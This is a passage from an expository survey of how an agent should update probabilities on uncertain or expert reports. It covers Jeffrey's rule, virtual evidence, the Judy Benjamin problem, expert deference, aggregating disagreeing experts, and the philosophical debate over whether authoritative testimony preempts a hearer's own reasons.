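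In Voorbraak's main example, adapted from Philippe Smets, a crime boss ordered a murder and tossed a fair coin to choose between a male and a female killer. Mary was the only woman available, and the men were Peter and Paul. The police don't know how he would have chosen between the men, so they keep every distribution that gives Mary 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 between Peter and Paul.

The police might then learn that Peter was at a police station at the time of the murder. This is evidence about the case, so they condition every distribution on Peter's innocence. Mary's probability becomes an interval from 0.5 to 1, depending on how likely the boss was to choose Peter over Paul. Alternatively, an undercover agent might report that the boss had decided to use Paul if the coin called for a man. This also rules out Peter, but it does so by identifying the correct prior. The police discard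 every distribution that gives Peter a positive probability, and the remaining one gives Mary and Paul 0.5 each.

The order of constraining and conditioning matters. Suppose the police have already conditioned on Peter's alibi when a completely reliable agent reports that the boss would have tossed a second fair coin to choose between the men. The report requires Peter and Paul to have equal probabilities. Peter's is now zero, so applying the report to the current beliefs would reduce Paul's to zero as well and raise Mary's to 1. The police should instead return to their original distributions and keep the one that gives Peter and Paul 0.25 each. Conditioning that on the alibi gives Paul 1/3 and Mary 2/3. Voorbraak concludes that an agent should always constrain before she conditions, even if the information arrives in the opposite order, and so must remember her initial beliefs.

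The doctor faces the same problem if she has already seen the symptom when she learns the figure for the ward. The symptom had raised her probability for X from 0.05 to about 0.30. If she now set it to 0.7, she would discard the evidence from the symptom. She should instead replace the 0.05 with 0.7 and condition on the symptom again, which gives 0.95. Strictly speaking, she is replacing her prior rather than constraining it, because constraining narrows a set of priors and she had settled on a single one.

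### Choosing a method

*Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (Munk, Mead and Wood, 2022) proposes choosing the update method by the literal form of the report. If the report gives a distribution for a variable, the agent should use Jeffrey's rule. If it gives how well each value of the variable would explain the evidence, she should use virtual evidence. A third method, *distributional evidence*, is for reports of how a variable is distributed given a particular but unknown value of another quantity, as when someone repeats an experiment many times under the same conditions.

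Misinterpreting a reported probability can lead to a wrong conclusion. For example, a student drops a ball from one meter to measure gravity. The stopwatch shows 0.43 seconds, and the student takes the true time to be distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.03. Because the student has a distribution over the true time, Jeffrey's rule applies, and the result comfortably includes the true value of 9.81 meters per second squared. Treating the report as virtual evidence gives a somewhat different result that also includes the true value. Treating it as distributional evidence means interpreting the spread as real variation between repeated drops, which gives the true value a probability close to zero.

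The choice between Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence hardly matters when the prior is much vaguer than the report, because combining such a prior with the report gives nearly the same result as replacing it. Munk and colleagues also study a quantity with a bell-shaped prior. When the prior is centered on 1 and an equally precise report is centered on 2, Jeffrey's rule gives a mean of about 1.92 and virtual evidence about 1.48. When the prior is centered on 0 but is ten times as wide as the report, the means are 1.98 and 1.96.

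Munk and colleagues also warn that Jeffrey's rule may not fit the agent's own model. It fits only if the model could include some signal that would lead to the reported number by Bayes' rule. So if the doctor's prior is 0.05 and she plans to adopt whatever number the laboratory sends, she must expect those numbers to average 0.05. The laboratory can then send "0.7" for at most one such patient in 14. If she knows it sends "0.7" for half of them, either her prior is wrong or she should not adopt its numbers. They advise an agent in this position to revise her model or look for better data.

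Taken literally, "X has probability 0.7" suggests using Jeffrey's rule, but people use the same words to report a test's strength or a ward's average. The doctor should find out what the laboratory took into account before choosing how to update.

| What the 0.7 turns out to be | What the doctor should do |
|---|---|
| The strength of the laboratory's signal, without any prior | Use virtual evidence with a ratio of 7 to 3 |
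| A verdict that starts from the laboratory's own prior and ignores some of her evidence | Divide the laboratory's final odds by its initial odds, and use the result as virtual evidence |
| A verdict that covers everything she knows so far | Use Jeffrey's rule, and let new evidence change the result |
| A verdict that nothing she observes could improve | Hold X at 0.7, using iterative proportional fitting if there are several such reports |
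| The frequency of X among patients like this one | Replace her original prior, then condition again on all her evidence about this patient |

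## How should deference to an expert be written into the theory?

A doctor who drops her own probability for X and adopts the laboratory's 0.7 is *deferring* to the laboratory. Jeffrey's rule then adjusts her other beliefs, but it doesn't explain why she was entitled to adopt that number. *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020) compares three ways of building deference into probability theory. Its main example is a weather app that completely surprises its user by forecasting a 30% chance of a hurricane in London on Thursday.

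### Conditioning on the forecast

The orthodox approach, which statisticians call *supra-Bayesianism*, treats the forecast as evidence like any other. The user applies Bayes' rule to the fact that the app shows "30%."

Suppose she initially gave a hurricane a one-in-a-million chance. She thinks the app would show "30%" before one hurricane in ten, and on one in 100,000 other occasions. After she sees "30%", her probability for a hurricane is about 0.01.

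Roussos has four objections to this approach. There are so many experts, statements and possible numbers that nobody could have a prior for every combination. A Londoner may also never have thought about hurricanes, and so have no priors about them. If she does have one, her answer depends on it, even though she knows nothing about hurricanes and the forecasters know a great deal. Finally, the reported number doesn't appear in the formula. If the app had shown "60%" and she had assigned that display the same two likelihoods, she would still have ended at 0.01.

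A Bayesian can answer the first complaint by pointing out that people catch balls without doing trigonometry, and might likewise respond to forecasts as the formula requires without calculating anything. Roussos accepts this as a defense of a theory that only describes rational agents, but he wants a method that policymakers can follow. The Bayesian answers the complaints about the prior and the number by saying that the formula's generality is a strength. The user conditions on the fact that this app showed this number in these circumstances, so she can allow for the app's record and for anything suspicious. Roussos agrees that this matters when the user doubts the expert, but thinks it misses what is special about an expert she does not doubt.

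The Bayesian could add that the answer of 0.01 is due to the user's likelihoods. If she thought the app was well calibrated, she would think it about 430,000 times as likely to show "30%" when a hurricane is coming as when one isn't, and the formula would give 0.3. But supra-Bayesianism doesn't require her likelihoods to match her trust in the app.

### Deference in the prior

A second model adds that requirement. If H is the hurricane, then for every number x,

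P(H | the expert's probability for H is x) = x.

In 1988, the philosopher Haim Gaifman defined an expert as someone whose probability the agent will adopt merely on learning what it is. If the user's prior treats the forecaster as an expert in this sense, conditioning on the forecast of 0.3 makes her own probability 0.3.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, points out that this kind of deference involves trusting both the expert's information and her judgment. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 5%, but her listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. He still trusts her judgment, so he should adopt the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding:

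P(H | her probabilities are P′) = P′(H | his extra information).

Elga calls an advisor treated this way a *guru*. He thinks complete deference of either kind is rarely reasonable. If the forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, for example, her listener should conclude that she had gone crazy.

Roussos agrees that the second model makes the user respond to the reported number, and that one general rule is less of a burden than millions of separate priors. A defender can also say that the rule describes how the user would respond to a forecast, not opinions she already holds. But once she gives a hurricane a probability of 0.3, she should start to worry about her car parked outside. To work out the risk, she needs a prior probability of damage to the car given a hurricane, which she may never have had. The model also covers only one type of report, although experts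 report conditional probabilities, comparisons and expected values too.

### Deference as a constraint on the posterior

In Roussos's own model, the forecast only sets a condition on the user's new beliefs, new P(H) = 0.3, and is otherwise left out of the calculation. The user then applies whatever updating rule suits that condition, which for a single reported probability is usually Jeffrey's rule. When a completely reliable person tells her that it is raining, the condition is that rain has probability 1, and the rule is ordinary conditioning on the content of the report.

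She therefore needs no prior opinion about what the app would show, or even about hurricanes. Suppose she had considered only rain and sunshine, and gave each 0.5. She now gives a hurricane 0.3 and divides the remaining 0.7 in the old ratio, so rain and sunshine get 0.35 each. Her new probabilities are harder to determine if the report introduces a new distinction instead of a new alternative. Suppose she again starts with 0.5 each for rain and sunshine, but has never thought about temperature. If the app gives warm weather 0.6, her probability for warm rain could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5.

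Her worry about the car has no precise answer either, because the forecast doesn't include the chance that a hurricane would damage it. Roussos accepts that such gaps remain and attributes them to the general difficulty of learning about new possibilities.

| | Condition on the forecast | Deference in the prior | Constraint on the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user needs beforehand | Priors for the hurricane and for each possible forecast | A prior that matches each possible forecast | Nothing about the forecast |
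| Her new probability for a hurricane | Depends on her priors | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Can she later discount the forecast by conditioning? | Yes | Yes, if her prior covers the reason for doubt | No |

The last row shows the drawbacks of Roussos's simplification. If the company announces that "30%" was a test message, the user can't undo the forecast, just as the doctor couldn't undo a letter when she had entered only its content. The user also can't take account of how the app selects what to show. Roussos intends his model for cases in which nothing about the report raises suspicion, and these drawbacks matter little in those cases.

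### When deference in the prior breaks down

Reports of conditional probabilities cause a further problem for the second model. The philosopher Richard Bradley devised *Adams conditioning* for such reports. If an agent learns that B has probability q given A, her new probability for any statement Z is

new P(Z) = P(A) × [q × P(Z | A and B) + (1 − q) × P(Z | A and not B)] + P(Z and not A).

The rule leaves the probability of A unchanged and changes only how that probability is split between A with B and A without B. Roussos cites a proof that this is the only rule that adopts the reported figure and preserves everything the report doesn't cover.

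Suppose Chloe thinks there is a 5% chance that she has a mutated BRCA1 gene, which raises the risk of breast cancer. She plans to adopt whatever probability her doctor, Bert, gives for her having the mutation. She thinks that 30% of carriers develop breast cancer, but before she hears from Bert, she reads in a reputable journal that the figure is 75%. Bert already knew this figure, and it concerns carriers' risk of cancer rather than who is a carrier, so it seems that she should still defer to him.

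But if her deference is part of her prior, Adams conditioning can destroy it. Suppose she expects Bert to report either 0.025 or 0.65 and imagines 20,000 women in her position.

| | Women, before the journal | Of whom Bert reports 0.025 | Women, after the journal | Of whom Bert reports 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers who develop cancer | 300 | 60 | 750 | 150 |
| Other carriers | 700 | 420 | 250 | 150 |
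| Non-carriers | 19,000 | 18,720 | 19,000 | 18,720 |
| Share of carriers among those given 0.025 | | 0.025 | | 0.016 |

Adams conditioning keeps the frequency of Bert's reports the same within each row. He reports 0.025 for one in five of the carriers who develop cancer and for three in five of the others. Using the journal's figure moves carriers into the top row, where he makes that report less often. If he now reports 0.025, Chloe's probability of cancer will be 0.016, so she no longer defers to him.

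This happens whenever her figure for carriers changes and, among carriers, Bert's report is related to who develops cancer. She would still defer to him if he reported 0.025 equally often for both groups of carriers, or if he reported 0 or 1. A report of 1 makes her certain that she is a carrier only if he never gives it to non-carriers, and moving carriers from one row to another doesn't change that.

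The result seems odd because Chloe learned nothing from the journal about whether she has the mutation. It comes from keeping Bert's reporting frequencies fixed, which makes his 0.025 accurate if 30% of carriers develop cancer but not if 75% do. Since Bert knew the true figure all along, Chloe should have revised her view of how he reports.

Roussos's model avoids the conflict because Chloe has no opinions about what Bert would report. She sets her probability for the mutation to 0.025 when she hears from him, and Adams conditioning does not change it. If 10% of non-carriers develop breast cancer, the journal raises her estimate of her own risk only from 0.105 to 0.116.

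### The Judy Benjamin problem

Philosophers disagree about whether a report of a conditional probability should always leave the probability of its condition unchanged. Their main test case comes from Van Fraassen's *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981). Judy Benjamin, a soldier in the Blue Army, is lost during a war game. Blue and Red territory each contain a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. Before her radio gives out, her headquarters tells her that it can't be sure where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area.

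| Area | Before the message | Adams conditioning | Minimum relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue territory | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.533 |
| Red Headquarters Company | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.350 |
| Red Second Company | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.117 |

*Minimum relative entropy* picks the distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior among those that fit the message. Here, one part of that divergence measures the change in the balance between Blue and Red, and the other measures the change within Red, weighted by Red's new probability. Moving a little probability from Red to Blue reduces the total because it lowers the weight on the second part.

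If Judy swaps the old and new distributions in the formula, the weight becomes Red's old probability, which she can't change, and Blue stays at 0.5. In *Learning From Conditionals*, Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) defend this inverse measure, arguing that it promotes the accuracy of her beliefs. In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, Douven and Romeijn (2009) reach the same answer with a form of Jeffrey's rule, drawing on Bradley.

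Most people Van Fraassen asked also chose 0.5. Grove and Halpern (2013) explain in *Probability Update* why 0.533 is strange. Minimum relative entropy raises the probability of Blue for any uneven odds, whichever Red area they favor. Odds of 9 to 1 raise it to 0.59, and odds of 99 to 1 raise it to 0.65. So if Judy knew headquarters was about to announce uneven odds, by this rule she should raise the probability of Blue before hearing them. The wrong answer to the Monty Hall problem has the same fault.

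But 0.5 is hard to reconcile with ordinary conditioning. If headquarters had said that she was certainly not in the Red Second Company area, ordinary conditioning would have removed one of the four equal areas and raised the probability of Blue to 2/3. Minimum relative entropy approaches 2/3 smoothly as the odds become more extreme. Adams conditioning stays at 0.5 even for odds of a million to one, so the probability must jump to 2/3 if headquarters rules the area out completely.

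Grove and Halpern respond by conditioning on the message itself. They assume that headquarters would always report its odds between the two Red areas and nothing else, and that Judy trusts it. They also assume that she begins with a uniform distribution over the probabilities that headquarters might give the four areas. Judy then learns nothing from the odds about how likely headquarters thinks Red is, so her probability for Blue stays at 0.5 whatever the odds are. They acknowledge that other assumptions about headquarters would give other answers.

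McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, finds their assumptions unrealistic. They make headquarters about 390 times as likely to give Blue a probability between 0.267 and 0.268 as one below 0.001, although a headquarters with good evidence that Judy is in Red would give a probability in the lower range. McCutcheon also argues that always leaving the condition's probability unchanged leads to a contradiction. Suppose headquarters has ruled out only the Red Second Company area. It could report this by telling Judy that if she is in Red, she is in the Headquarters Company area. Leaving the probability of Red unchanged would then keep Blue at 1/2. Headquarters could also report it by telling her that if she is not in the Red Headquarters Company area, she is in Blue. Leaving the probability of that condition unchanged would keep the Red Headquarters Company area at 1/4 and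 raise Blue to 3/4. McCutcheon concludes that the right answer for this extreme case lies between 1/2 and 2/3, and doubts that anyone will find an exact one.

Minimum relative entropy still has defenders. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues that an intuitive approach to the Judy Benjamin case supports it and that its opponents misapply independence assumptions. In *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* (2019), McCutcheon discusses Anubav Vasudevan's suggestion that the rule suits a listener who assumes that her informant left out nothing relevant. The story doesn't settle whether Judy should assume this, so it doesn't give her enough information to choose a rule.

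In some cases, a conditional report seems to make its condition more likely, and rightly so. McNamara (2024) cites an example from Douven and Romeijn in which Harry is surprised to see his friend Sue buying a ski outfit, and thinks she probably failed a recent exam. Another friend then tells him that if she passed, her father will take her skiing. Harry now thinks it more likely that she passed, whereas Adams conditioning would leave that probability unchanged. Eva and colleagues reply that Harry has also learned about the outfit, and that conditioning on both facts can make it more likely that she passed. This only partly answers the problem, because they treat the friend's remark as ruling out that Sue passed and gets no trip, which can never make passing more likely. In their calculation, the whole increase comes from the outfit. Harry does better to include the friend's remark in his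 model and consider when the friend would make it.

### Experts who doubt themselves

Deference in the prior also fails when an expert is unsure of her own expertise. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call such experts *modest* in *Deference Done Better*. Suppose the expert is whichever of Ann and Ben is the better-informed forecaster, and a listener gives each a probability of 0.5. If Ann is the expert, she is 90% confident of it, and if Ben is, he is 80% confident of it. If the listener assumes that Ann is the expert, he must be 100% confident that she is. Ann is only 90% confident, so he can't adopt all her opinions.

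A popular fix is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Ann would then be certain too, and the conflict disappears. Dorst and colleagues object that this also permits deference to people who are systematically wrong. Suppose instead that whichever of the two is the expert gives the other an 80% chance of being the expert. Each would still become certain on learning that they were the expert, so the revised principle allows the listener to defer to the expert. But if he let the expert bet on who the expert was, the expert would always pick the wrong person.

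Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference in terms of decisions. An agent defers to an expert if, for any decision, she would rather use the expert's probabilities, whatever they turn out to be, than her own. The original Ann and Ben pass this test, because whichever of them is the expert would bet correctly. The test is equivalent to *Total Trust*: for any quantity and any threshold, if the agent learns that the expert's estimate is at least that high, her own estimate should be at least that high too. This must hold for all quantities, not just probabilities. In one of their examples it holds for probabilities, but the expert would always accept a bet on which the agent expects to lose 0.26 units.

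An agent who totally trusts an expert also expects the expert's estimates to be more accurate than her own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy. If the expert is certain of her own expertise and the agent defers to her on every question, Total Trust again requires the agent to match her probabilities exactly. If the expert is modest, meaning unsure of her own expertise, the agent may have to be more confident than the expert is. For example, an agent who learns that the expert gives a probability of at least 0.9 to Ann being the expert should be certain that Ann is the expert, because Ben would have given it only 0.2.

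### Experts who disagree

None of this settles what to do when one expert reports 0.3 and another 0.6, since an agent who defers to each in turn again ends with the last number she heard. Roussos's model can handle compatible reports, such as "above 0.5" from one expert and "below 0.6" from another, because the agent can adopt the range between them. If no probability satisfies both reports, he suggests combining them before deferring, or asking the experts to agree on a single report.

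Averaging, the obvious way to combine experts' reports, rarely gives the same result as conditioning on them. Suppose a doctor and two specialists all start with a prior of 0.05 for X, and each specialist then examines separate evidence that the doctor hasn't seen. Both report 0.3, so any average of their reports is 0.3. But each specialist's evidence multiplied the odds of X by about 8. If the two sets of evidence are independent given whether X is true, the doctor should multiply her odds by about 8 twice, which raises her probability to about 0.78. If both specialists saw the same evidence, 0.3 is right.

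The weights can't be fixed in advance either. If one specialist has learned that X is false and reports 0, the doctor should assign X a probability of 0 whatever the other specialist reports. A weighted average guarantees this only if it gives the other report no weight. If the other specialist is the one who has learned that X is false, the first report must get no weight instead.

This problem isn't limited to reports of 0 and 1. Suppose the doctor would adopt either specialist's probability if it were the only one she heard, and plans to average the two if she hears both. After hearing the first specialist report r, she should expect her final probability to be r on average, since otherwise she should already have moved. Her final probability is an average of r and the second report, so she must also expect the second report to be r on average. The same reasoning applies if she hears the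 second specialist first. If R₁ and R₂ are the two reports, the average values of R₁ × R₂, R₁² and R₂² must therefore all be equal, and so

average of (R₁ − R₂)² = average of R₁² − 2 × average of R₁R₂ + average of R₂² = 0.

Averaging with fixed positive weights therefore agrees with conditioning only when the specialists always give the same report. Giving some weight to the doctor's own prior doesn't remove this restriction.

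The argument doesn't cover people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Elga imagines two friends who watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won, though each had thought the other just as good a judge. He argues that each should now think they are equally likely to be right. If one could reasonably be 70% confident that he was right, the disagreement alone would give him evidence that he was the better judge, which Elga considers absurd.

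## Does a trusted report replace the agent's own reasons?

A hearer who defers to an expert often has her own evidence on the question, and philosophers disagree about what she should do with it. Some think she should treat the expert's word as strong evidence and weigh it with everything else she knows. Defenders of *preemption* think the expert's word replaces her other reasons, so she should stop relying on them for that question.

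### From political authority to belief

Linda Zagzebski gave preemption its best-known defense in 2012. She argues that an authority's belief gives the hearer a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces her other reasons rather than adding to them. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, explains how Zagzebski modeled this on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Raz holds that a law or an order should reflect the reasons people already have and replace them, so that people follow it instead of weighing those reasons again. On his view, an authority is normally legitimate if people act on their reasons better by following its orders than by deciding for themselves. Similarly, Zagzebski holds that a hearer should treat someone as an authority on what to believe if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the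 truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out herself.

Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but thinks Zagzebski follows Raz too closely. A government can create a reason to drive on the left by ordering people to do so, but an expert can't create a good reason to believe something by saying it. If she has no good reason herself, her word is misleading. Keren therefore describes authority as the power to pass on one's own good reasons. He also finds Zagzebski's test too weak. Suppose Al is hopeless at some subject and Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less hopeless. Al would make fewer mistakes by following Sue, but that doesn't justify him in believing her.

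Keren bases preemption on trust, which he thinks always involves declining to take precautions. Parents who install hidden cameras don't trust the babysitter. Similarly, a hearer who checks a speaker's word against other evidence as a precaution doesn't trust the speaker.

McMyler doubts that reasons for belief can work the way orders do in Raz's theory. There, an order is partly a reason not to act on certain other reasons, and a person can act on a reason or refrain from doing so. But a reason for belief has to bear on whether some statement is true, and "believing X because of this evidence" is not a statement.

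Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, avoid this difficulty by treating preemption as undercutting, a familiar effect of new evidence on old. An *undercutting defeater* is information that a piece of evidence doesn't support what it seemed to support. In an example from Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority*, Fred sees some widgets that look red, and then a trustworthy colleague tells him they are under a red light. They may still be red, but their appearance no longer gives him a reason to think so. Constantin and Grundmann argue that an authority's belief undercuts a layperson's evidence in the same way, because she learns that someone has already evaluated that evidence better than she can.

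### The argument from better performance

The main argument for preemption also comes from Raz. In his example, an investor must decide whether to sell some shares, and all she knows about her adviser is that he gets such decisions right more often than she does. Her error rate falls to his if she always follows him, but stays higher if she sometimes follows her own judgment instead.

Suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time and the investor 70%, and their errors are independent. In 100 decisions they will disagree about 34 times, and the adviser will be right in 27 of those cases. If the investor always follows him, she will make 90 correct decisions. If she follows her own judgment in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will make about 80.

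Zagzebski applies this argument to belief, but Keren objects that a believer has an option the investor lacks. An investor who doesn't decide whether to sell her shares keeps them, whereas someone who is unsure what to believe can suspend judgment. If the investor were forming beliefs and accepted the adviser's view only when she independently agreed with it, she would have 63 true beliefs and 3 false ones, instead of 90 and 10. If suspending judgment counts as zero, that is an improvement only if she considers a false belief more than about 3.9 times as bad as a true belief is good.

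Another gap in the argument is that it gives the investor a reason to do whatever the adviser recommends, but not to ignore her own judgment when deciding how confident to be. The adviser is right in about 95% of the cases where the two agree and 79% of those where they disagree, so she should follow him in both but be more confident when they agree. If she matches her confidence to these rates, her Brier score, for which lower is better, is 0.084, compared with 0.090 if she is 90% confident every time.

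Grundmann argues instead that an expert has usually considered all of the layperson's evidence and weighed it well. A layperson who adds that evidence to the expert's judgment will end up with a different degree of belief from the expert's, and probably a worse one, because she has counted something twice or weighed it badly. Grundmann imagines Sara, a pupil who learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had that experience too.

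Grundmann restricts this argument to hearers who have no reason to think that they have evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that more than one response to the evidence would be rational.

### When a report makes other evidence irrelevant

Probability theory gives an exact condition for preemption. Let R be the authority's report and E the hearer's own evidence. After the report, E multiplies her odds for X by

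P(E | X and R) / P(E | not X and R).

If this ratio is 1, E makes no difference, so conditioning on everything she knows gives the same answer as relying on the report alone.

Suppose a patient thinks she has a 50% chance of having condition X. She then tests positive on a home test that comes out positive for 75% of people with X and 25% of people without it, which is a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. Her physician then tells her that the probability she has X is 0.9.

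The physician may also have started from even odds and used both the home test and a second, independent test of the same strength. Two positive results give odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. She would have reported 0.5 after one positive and one negative result, and 0.1 after two negatives. Her report of 0.9 therefore implies that the home test was positive, so the patient should stay at 0.9. But if the physician reached 0.9 from independent evidence and never saw the home test, the patient should multiply 9 to 1 by 3, which gives 27 to 1, or about 0.96.

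| The patient's own evidence | The physician has used it | The physician has not used it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 for X | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 3 to 1 against X | 0.90 | 0.75 |

A patient who has a positive test but isn't sure whether the physician used it should give X a probability between 0.9, the right value if the physician did, and 0.96, the right value if not. If she still thinks it 80% likely after hearing the report that the physician used the test, her probability for X should be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.96, or about 0.91.

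Both sides can accept these figures. Grundmann agrees that an expert's word doesn't preempt evidence the expert hasn't considered, and someone who insists on weighing all the evidence can give no further weight to evidence the report already reflects. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often experts have already made good use of what laypeople know.

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, doubts that laypeople can take for granted that an authority has considered their reasons. He retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński about his time as a trainee pilot. Bocheński had carefully planned a flight that passed a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining why. Bocheński followed him, but couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons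 for flying higher.

Constantin and Grundmann reply that a claim falls outside an authority's expertise if a layperson can check it just as well. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson looks up on a clear evening and can't see it. She may then rely on her own eyes. Jäger objects that the astronomer would also lose his authority if she did see the comet, which is odd. Probability theory explains this more simply. Her observation is new evidence that the astronomer couldn't have used when he made the prediction, so it counts whether or not it supports his prediction.

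### Weighing the authority's word with the rest

Jennifer Lackey holds that expert testimony is always evidence for the hearer to weigh with everything else. She and Zagzebski both discuss a doctor who tells a patient to take an absurd number of pills (4,000 an hour in Grundmann's version). Lackey argues that if the doctor's word replaces everything the patient knows about pills, the patient has no basis for rejecting it.

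Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Grundmann defends preemption but thinks this answer fails, because a reason that no longer counts can't overturn what displaced it. In the same way, looking at the widgets again can't show Fred that the light isn't red. Grundmann would let the patient use only reasons from outside the doctor's field, such as the fact that other doctors disagree. He also warns that true statements can sound absurd. If someone added 12 meters to a rope that fitted tightly around the equator, the rope would hang about 1.9 meters above the ground all the way around, though most people guess that the gap would be close to zero.

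Conditioning supports Lackey's view of the pill case. Competent doctors almost never prescribe 4,000 pills an hour, so unless the patient is already certain that her doctor is reliable, she should conclude that something has gone wrong. The comparison with Fred fails because red light makes white widgets look red, so their appearance is no evidence about the light, whereas the patient's knowledge of pills does help her judge whether the doctor is making sense. Grundmann allows for something like this when a hearer has only weak evidence that the speaker is an expert.

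Lackey also worries about people who grow up among extremists and sincerely judge the group's leaders to be the best guides to the truth. If the leaders' word replaces their own reasons, they can't correct what they have learned. Jäger replies that this is a problem only if anyone the hearer *believes* to be better informed counts as an authority. If an authority must actually be better informed, the leaders don't qualify. He admits that this doesn't help people who have picked the wrong authorities.

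A hearer may also agree with the authority for a good reason of her own. Jäger reports Katherine Dormandy's argument that this reason and the authority's belief together support the claim better than the authority's word alone, if the two are logically independent and neither makes the other less likely.

These conditions are not sufficient. Suppose a physician starts from even odds, sees three independent tests, each as strong as the home test, and reports 0.75. Two of the tests must have been positive and one negative. The patient knows that the first test was positive. That result makes a report of 0.75 more likely, and neither the result nor the report implies the other, yet the probability of X is 0.75 whether or not the patient takes that result into account. Dormandy is right about cases where the authority hasn't used the hearer's reason, as with the home test that the physician never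 saw.

Jäger's alternative doesn't depend on probabilities. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), he contrasts Zagzebski's "Hobbesian" approach with a "Socratic" one, in which an authority helps people see how their own reasons bear on a question. Good teachers usually want their pupils to understand where they went wrong rather than drop their reasons and copy the answer. This is a good objection to preemption as an account of teaching, but a patient who wants to know whether she has X may not need to understand why, and preemption may still give her the right probability.

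### The intern who agrees

In *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices*, Leonard (2025) raises an objection based on people who are nearly experts. Fiona's foot hurts, and she takes a test to find out whether she has Condition A or Condition B. Irene, a medical intern, and Phyllis, an experienced physician, examine the results independently. Irene tells Fiona that she has A, and then Phyllis says so too. Leonard thinks Fiona should be at least slightly more confident than if she had heard only from Phyllis. But if Phyllis's word replaces all of Fiona's other evidence, including Irene's opinion, Fiona should be equally confident in both cases.

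Leonard gives no numbers, but a simple model supports him. Suppose A and B are equally likely beforehand, and the results favor the correct condition 95% of the time. Phyllis reads the results correctly 98% of the time and Irene 80%, and their mistakes are independent.

| What Fiona hears | Probability of Condition A |
|---|---|
| Only Phyllis, who says A | 0.932 |
| Both say A | 0.945 |
| Phyllis says A, Irene says B | 0.882 |

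Irene has no evidence beyond what Phyllis has, but her agreement makes it less likely that Phyllis misread the results. The results themselves are sometimes misleading, however, so Fiona's probability could not rise above 0.95 even if a hundred good readers agreed.

Leonard considers three replies. One treats apprentices as authorities, so that Irene's opinion still counts. In response, he supposes that Fiona is an apprentice too, and that she has read the results herself and also thinks she has A. Irene is now her equal and so can't be an authority for her, but their agreement still seems to be a reason for Fiona to be more confident.

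Another reply, drawing on Dormandy's work, is that an authority's word replaces only the evidence against it. Fiona would then count Irene's agreement with the authority but not her disagreement. Leonard answers that Fiona should be less confident if Irene says B, as the bottom row of the table shows.

A defender could also say that Phyllis stops being an authority when Irene disagrees with her. Leonard accepts that Phyllis could lose her standing by prescribing something outrageous. But an intern's dissent suggests only that she is slightly less reliable than she seemed, and still reliable enough to be an expert. If the mere possibility of error disqualified her, no fallible doctor could be an authority. Leonard concludes that authorities are advisors, whose word is the same kind of evidence as anyone else's, but stronger.

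A defender of preemption could also reply that, in Leonard's story, Phyllis hears Irene's diagnosis before giving her own. If Phyllis took it into account and reported a probability, she would say 0.945 when Irene agreed and 0.882 when she didn't. Fiona could then adopt Phyllis's number, and adding Irene's opinion would count it twice. Leonard's objection therefore works against preemption when an authority gives a verdict without a probability, or ignores what her juniors think. Doctors often give such verdicts, so this is still a serious limitation of preemption.

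Hauswald criticizes weakened forms of preemption in *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* (2021). He argues that some can't explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority, and that others can explain this but have different faults, such as neglecting how much the justification of one belief depends on many others. In *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025), Jarczewski asks what duties people would still have toward those who know better if they rejected preemption, given the risk that authorities will abuse their position.

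### When the source is fully reliable

If the hearer takes the authority's false-report rate to be zero, a report of X raises her probability for X to 1. Other evidence can't then change that probability, and the two sides no longer disagree about what it should be. If Fiona regarded Phyllis as fully reliable, Irene's opinion couldn't change Fiona's confidence in what Phyllis reported.

The dispute then moves to the earlier question of what the agent may use to decide that the source is fully reliable. Lackey would let her use everything she knows, including her views on the matter reported. Grundmann would exclude her reasons from within the expert's field.

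The sides can also disagree about which reasons the patient's belief rests on. Jäger objects that preemption detaches people's beliefs from good reasons that already supported them. This could matter if the source later withdrew its report. If the patient started at even odds and a positive home test raised her probability to 0.75, she should then return to 0.75, not 0.5, provided her model allows for a withdrawal. Preemption allows this on Grundmann's account, because the replaced reasons still exist and are unusable only while the authority's report stands. They also remain usable for other questions. For example, a rash that first made her suspect X may still help her judge how severe X is.

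McMyler describes a difference between people and instruments that probabilities don't capture. A driver may let a navigation device's directions replace her own reasons, but she can't hold the device responsible if she gets lost. A person who tells her something is true accepts part of the responsibility for her believing it. A thermometer and a scientist could be equally reliable about the temperature and justify the same degree of belief, but only the scientist could owe someone an explanation if the figure were wrong.
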